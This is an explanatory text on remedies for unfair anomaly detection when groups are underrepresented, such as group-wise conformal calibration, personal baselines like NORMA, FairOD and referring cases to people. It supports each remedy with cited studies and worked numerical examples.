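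Developers who cannot recruit more people sometimes count their existing cases more than once. Wang, Han and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Beyond Fairness* with a classifier that detects Parkinson's disease from a ten-second vowel sound. Patients made up 63% of the recordings from people over 55 but only 7% of those from younger people. The table gives average precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, summarised across all thresholds.

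| Method | Aged 55 or under | Over 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Repeating young patients' recordings | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Training the classifier to ignore age | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Masking age-related sounds and combining five models | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Repeating recordings helped very little, probably because it added no new patients. With a second type of network, it slightly lowered the younger group's score. The most successful method used one network to find the parts of each recording that revealed the speaker's age, then blanked them out. The gap between the two groups' scores overstates the unfairness, since guessing would score 0.07 for the younger group and 0.63 for the older one.

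A detector can also draw on other scans during use, as Githinji and colleagues' brain-tumour detector does. It takes scans in batches of 16, finds each scan's 12 nearest neighbours and mixes their compressed codes into that scan's code before rebuilding the picture. At the threshold the researchers chose, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 70% to 77%, while the share of tumours caught fell only slightly, from 92% to 91%. With six neighbours, the AUROC did not improve.

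The healthy test scans closely resembled the training scans, so this experiment does not show whether batch comparison helps a missing group. It may not, because a scan from a group that makes up 5% of patients has a 46% chance of being the only one from that group in its batch. Even if the batch included one or two others from the group, most of the scan's 12 neighbours would come from other groups.

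### Group traits in the model

A model can instead include the group as a predictor, alongside traits like age:

predicted value = a + b × age + c × group

Here c is the average difference between the groups. For the shifted group it would be −1, so the model would measure each member's deviation from −1 and the false positive rate would fall to 4.6%. But c adjusts only the average, so it would not help the group with the wider spread in the first worked example unless the model also estimated that group's spread separately. The estimate of c can also be poor when a group is small, which may be why adding race to the brain model left many differences for Asian participants in UK Biobank.

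This remedy requires the user to know each person's group and be allowed to use that information. *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) points out that the law sometimes forbids decision-makers to use traits such as race or sex. It also describes an argument against such bans, which is that women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores sex exaggerates women's risk. Wisconsin has adopted separate tools for women and men for this reason.

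### Separate limits, and people assigned to the wrong group

If the shifted group has its own limits, set two standard deviations either side of its mean, they are −3 and +1. This corrects the errors for people who belong to the group but creates the same errors for people assigned to it by mistake.

| Healthy person's true group | Flagged under the general limits (−2 and +2) | Flagged under the group's limits (−3 and +1) |
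|---|---|---|
| Shifted group (mean −1) | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reference group (mean 0) | 4.6% | 16.0% |

Applying the shifted group's limits to someone from the reference group may also leave an illness undetected. If illness lowers the value by 3, the general limits detect 84% of ill people in the reference group, while the shifted group's limits detect only 50%.

The value of separate limits therefore depends on how accurately people can be assigned to groups. The Duffy-null blood intervals rely on a cheap test, whereas assigning people by race would misclassify the 36% of Black participants in one Boston database who were not Duffy-null. If 36% were misassigned in this example, the separate limits would flag 8.7% of healthy people assigned to the group, compared with 11.9% under the general limits. There would be fewer false alarms overall, but two-thirds of those remaining would affect people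 assigned to the wrong group.

### Conformal prediction by group

The example assumes that someone knows the shape of the group's distribution. Conformal prediction sets a threshold without that knowledge, and it works with any detector. The developer sets aside n healthy cases that played no part in fitting the detector, called the calibration set, and compares each new case with them. In the version that Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, the new case gets a p-value:

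p = (1 + number of calibration cases scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

To allow a false positive rate of 5%, the developer flags every case with a p-value of 0.05 or less. Suppose the calibration set has 99 people, three of whom score at least as high as the new patient. Including the patient, four of the 100 people score that high, so the p-value is 0.04 and the system flags the patient. A healthy patient who resembles the calibration cases is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, and so has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five and being flagged.

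With one calibration set for everybody, the guarantee holds only on average across groups. To make it hold for each group, the developer compares people only with healthy members of their own group. Romano and colleagues tested the idea on a related task, predicting how much medical care 15,656 Americans would use, with ranges meant to contain the true figure for 90% of people. With pooled calibration, the ranges covered 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. Calibrating by group brought coverage to about 90% for each, but it made the ranges for white people about 8% wider and therefore less informative. A better model, which also predicted how much people would vary, came close to equal coverage even with pooled calibration.

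The guarantee needs a minimum number of cases. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration cases is 1/(n + 1), so with fewer than 19 the system never flags anyone at the 0.05 level. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove that a broad class of rules using only the group's own data has the same limitation and must fall back on the most permissive threshold when there are too few cases. Methods that borrow data from other groups might avoid this.

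Even 19 cases are too few to be reliable, because the 5% is an average over the calibration sets a developer might draw. With 19 cases, the threshold has a 14% chance of flagging more than 10% of the group's healthy members, compared with a chance below 1% with 199 cases.

Small groups become a serious problem when people belong to several groups at once. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, most of which have hardly any members. A developer could calibrate on each trait separately and flag only people who are unusual for every group they belong to. This would keep the guarantee for each group but miss more illness. Aldirawi and Guo compare a similar method with one that calibrates the combined result directly, and neither is always better. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to fractional membership, for use when a person's group is unobserved.

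The guarantee also fails if new cases do not resemble the calibration cases. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) gives an extreme example from particle physics. The detector looked for signs of a new particle in one range of masses and was calibrated on collisions in neighbouring ranges. But its scores also depended on mass, so ordinary collisions in the range under study looked unusual. Taken at face value, these collisions amounted to a discovery at 46 standard deviations, where physicists usually require five. Giving more weight to the calibration collisions that resembled those under study removed the false signal.

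The guarantee also doesn't cover sensitivity. A detector that scored people at random would satisfy it. For the wider group in the worked example, the correct limits of −3 and +3 lower the false positive rate from 18.2% to 4.6%, but they also lower sensitivity from 75% to 50%. If the calibration set includes people whose health has already suffered, as critics of separate lung norms suspect, the guarantee will still hold, but the norm will hide the harm.

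### A person's own past

A personal baseline compares patients with their own earlier results, so nobody has to assign them to a group. Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers*, tested the idea on almost 2 billion blood results. They found that most measurements vary less within one person than between people. For the size and number of red blood cells, the variation within a person was about 0.2 to 0.6 times the variation between people. For potassium, sodium, glucose and calcium, the ratio was 0.7 to 1.2, so a personal baseline helps less.

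The study compared three kinds of interval, and the table shows the share of tests that each one flagged. The population interval was the ordinary reference interval. The personal interval extended two standard deviations either side of the mean of the main cluster of a patient's earlier results. The third interval came from NORMA, a neural network that combines a patient's history with the population interval.

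| Patients | Population interval | NORMA | Personal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli outpatients | 29.6% | 39.1% | 46.8% |
| US intensive care patients | 50.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% |
| South Korean surgical patients | 35.1% | 42.5% | 57.0% |

A personal interval can flag more tests because it is usually narrower than the population's. If someone's results average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, their personal limits are −1 and +1, so a result of 1.2 is abnormal for them but within the population's limits of −2 and +2. That flag may be useful if something has changed. But personal intervals also produce false alarms because they are based on few results. When the mean and standard deviation are estimated from five past tests, limits meant to flag 4.6% of a healthy person's results will flag about 14% on average, and with 20 tests they will still flag about 7%.

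The study's rules also partly determine the order of the columns. Shah and colleagues counted every result outside the population interval as abnormal under all three methods, so NORMA and the personal interval could only add flags. They also excluded patients whose personal average lay outside the population interval, to keep existing disease out of the baselines. The study therefore cannot show whether a personal baseline helps healthy people with unusual averages, such as Duffy-null patients with low white cell counts, who might benefit most.

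That exclusion is there because personal baselines can include results from a lasting illness, which is their main weakness. Suppose a patient's first five results are close to 0 and an illness then raises the next five to about 3. A baseline computed from all ten has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.7, so another result of 3 looks normal. If the illness began before the first test, the baseline contains no healthy results.

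NORMA limits this by using the population interval in every prediction. It labels each past result low, normal or high by that interval, then estimates where the next result should fall if it is normal. Its range stops narrowing after about 30 past results, so a long illness cannot completely determine the baseline. But a population interval that is wrong for the patient's group will distort NORMA's range too. For some healthy Duffy-null patients, NORMA would label ordinary white cell counts "low" and probably predict a range that is too high.

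NORMA's extra flags were more informative than the personal interval's. Among Israeli patients with a normal result by the population interval, 30 of every 100 whom NORMA flagged died during follow-up of up to ten years, compared with 24 of every 100 whom the personal interval flagged. For chronic kidney disease, the figures were 46 and 39. Yet NORMA did not predict deaths better overall. On a measure similar to the AUROC, it scored 0.752, the population interval 0.758 and the personal interval 0.748. All three predictions also used age and sex, which may account for most of the accuracy.

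### Making the flag rates equal

Some developers aim directly for the same share of flags in every group. FairOD, which Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) introduced in *FairOD*, is an autoencoder trained to minimise a sum of three penalties:

L = α × (rebuilding error) + (1 − α) × (parity penalty) + γ × (ranking penalty)

The parity penalty is the size of the correlation between deviation score and group membership, so it pushes the groups' average scores together. With this penalty alone, a detector could equalise the flagging rates by flagging one group's real faults and a random selection from the other group, which Shekhar and colleagues call "laziness". The ranking penalty discourages this by keeping the order within each group close to that of an ordinary autoencoder. The weights α and γ set the balance. FairOD needs people's group membership only during training, which may help where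 the law forbids using it in decisions.

On four real datasets and two simulated ones, FairOD brought flag rates close to equal across groups and detected anomalies about as well as the ordinary autoencoder. It was also the detector that remained robust when Ding and colleagues reduced the number of samples from one group in their simulations.

The main objection to forcing equal flag rates is that true fault rates may differ. In an earlier example, 5% of one group and 20% of another were ill, and a detector that treated both alike was right to flag them at different rates, 8.5% and 20.5%. If the groups are the same size and a developer forces both rates to the average, the first rises and the second falls to 14.5%.

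| Group | Healthy members flagged, before → after | Ill members caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% ill | 4.6% → 10.4% | 84% → 92% |
| 20% ill | 4.6% → 1.1% | 84% → 68% |

The healthier group gets more than twice as many false alarms, and the detector misses twice as many ill people in the other group. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) confirms that equal flag rates and equal error rates are compatible when the groups have the same rate of true faults.

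Ding and colleagues, who include one of FairOD's creators, found this weakness in simulations. When they removed some of the faulty cases from one group, FairOD and three other detectors flagged that group more often than its new fault rate warranted. FairOD also raised more false alarms for a group when some of its members misreported their group and changed related details to match.

### Declining to judge

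The last remedy is for the system to pass cases that its reference population does not cover to a person, without giving a verdict. It could do this when a case is far from all the reference cases, or when the case's group has too few members for calibration. Conformal prediction provides another trigger. Araz and Spannowsky note that p-values for known normal cases should be evenly spread between 0 and 1. If a clinic tests 200 healthy members of a new group, about 10 should have p-values of 0.05 or less. If 32 do, the calibration set does not fit that group.

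The evidence for declining is mostly indirect, since none of these studies measured what happened to the people a system declined to judge. The extra staff time is easier to estimate. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients belong to the shifted group and five of those 50 are ill. The ordinary detector would flag about seven healthy members and catch two or three of the ill ones. If the system declined to judge the group, doctors would have to examine all 50. They might find every ill patient, but the group would wait longer for an answer than everyone else.

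A detector's output must also distinguish cases it could not assess from normal results. A conformal detector with too few calibration cases from a group would raise no alarms for that group, and a user who saw no alarms might conclude that all its members were healthy.

For AI agents, declining could be temporary. A developer could have people review an agent's first runs with a new tool, then use the runs they approve as a calibration set for that tool.

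### Which remedy suits which situation

The choice depends partly on which error does more harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that only leads to a second look. Equal false positive rates matter more for a decision to detain someone. Separate thresholds for each group can equalise either rate, but usually not both.

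| Situation | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| Healthy members are easy to recruit, but users will not know who belongs to the group | Broader reference population |
| Groups differ mainly in their averages, and users know and may use each person's traits | Traits added to the model |
| An accurate test identifies members, and follow-up shows that their unusual values are healthy | Separate limits |
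| The same person or animal has many earlier results from a time of known good health | Personal baseline, with population limits as a check |
| There is good evidence that true fault rates are equal | Equal flag rates |
| The group has very few reference cases, or nobody knows whether its unusual values are healthy | No automatic verdict |

Developers can also combine remedies. In Romano and colleagues' test, fitting one model to everybody and then calibrating it by group gave the narrowest ranges of any method with a guarantee for each group. Fitting a separate model to each group gave slightly wider ranges, because each model was trained on fewer people. A hospital could calibrate a shared model by group for groups with a few hundred healthy members, and send patients from smaller groups to a doctor.
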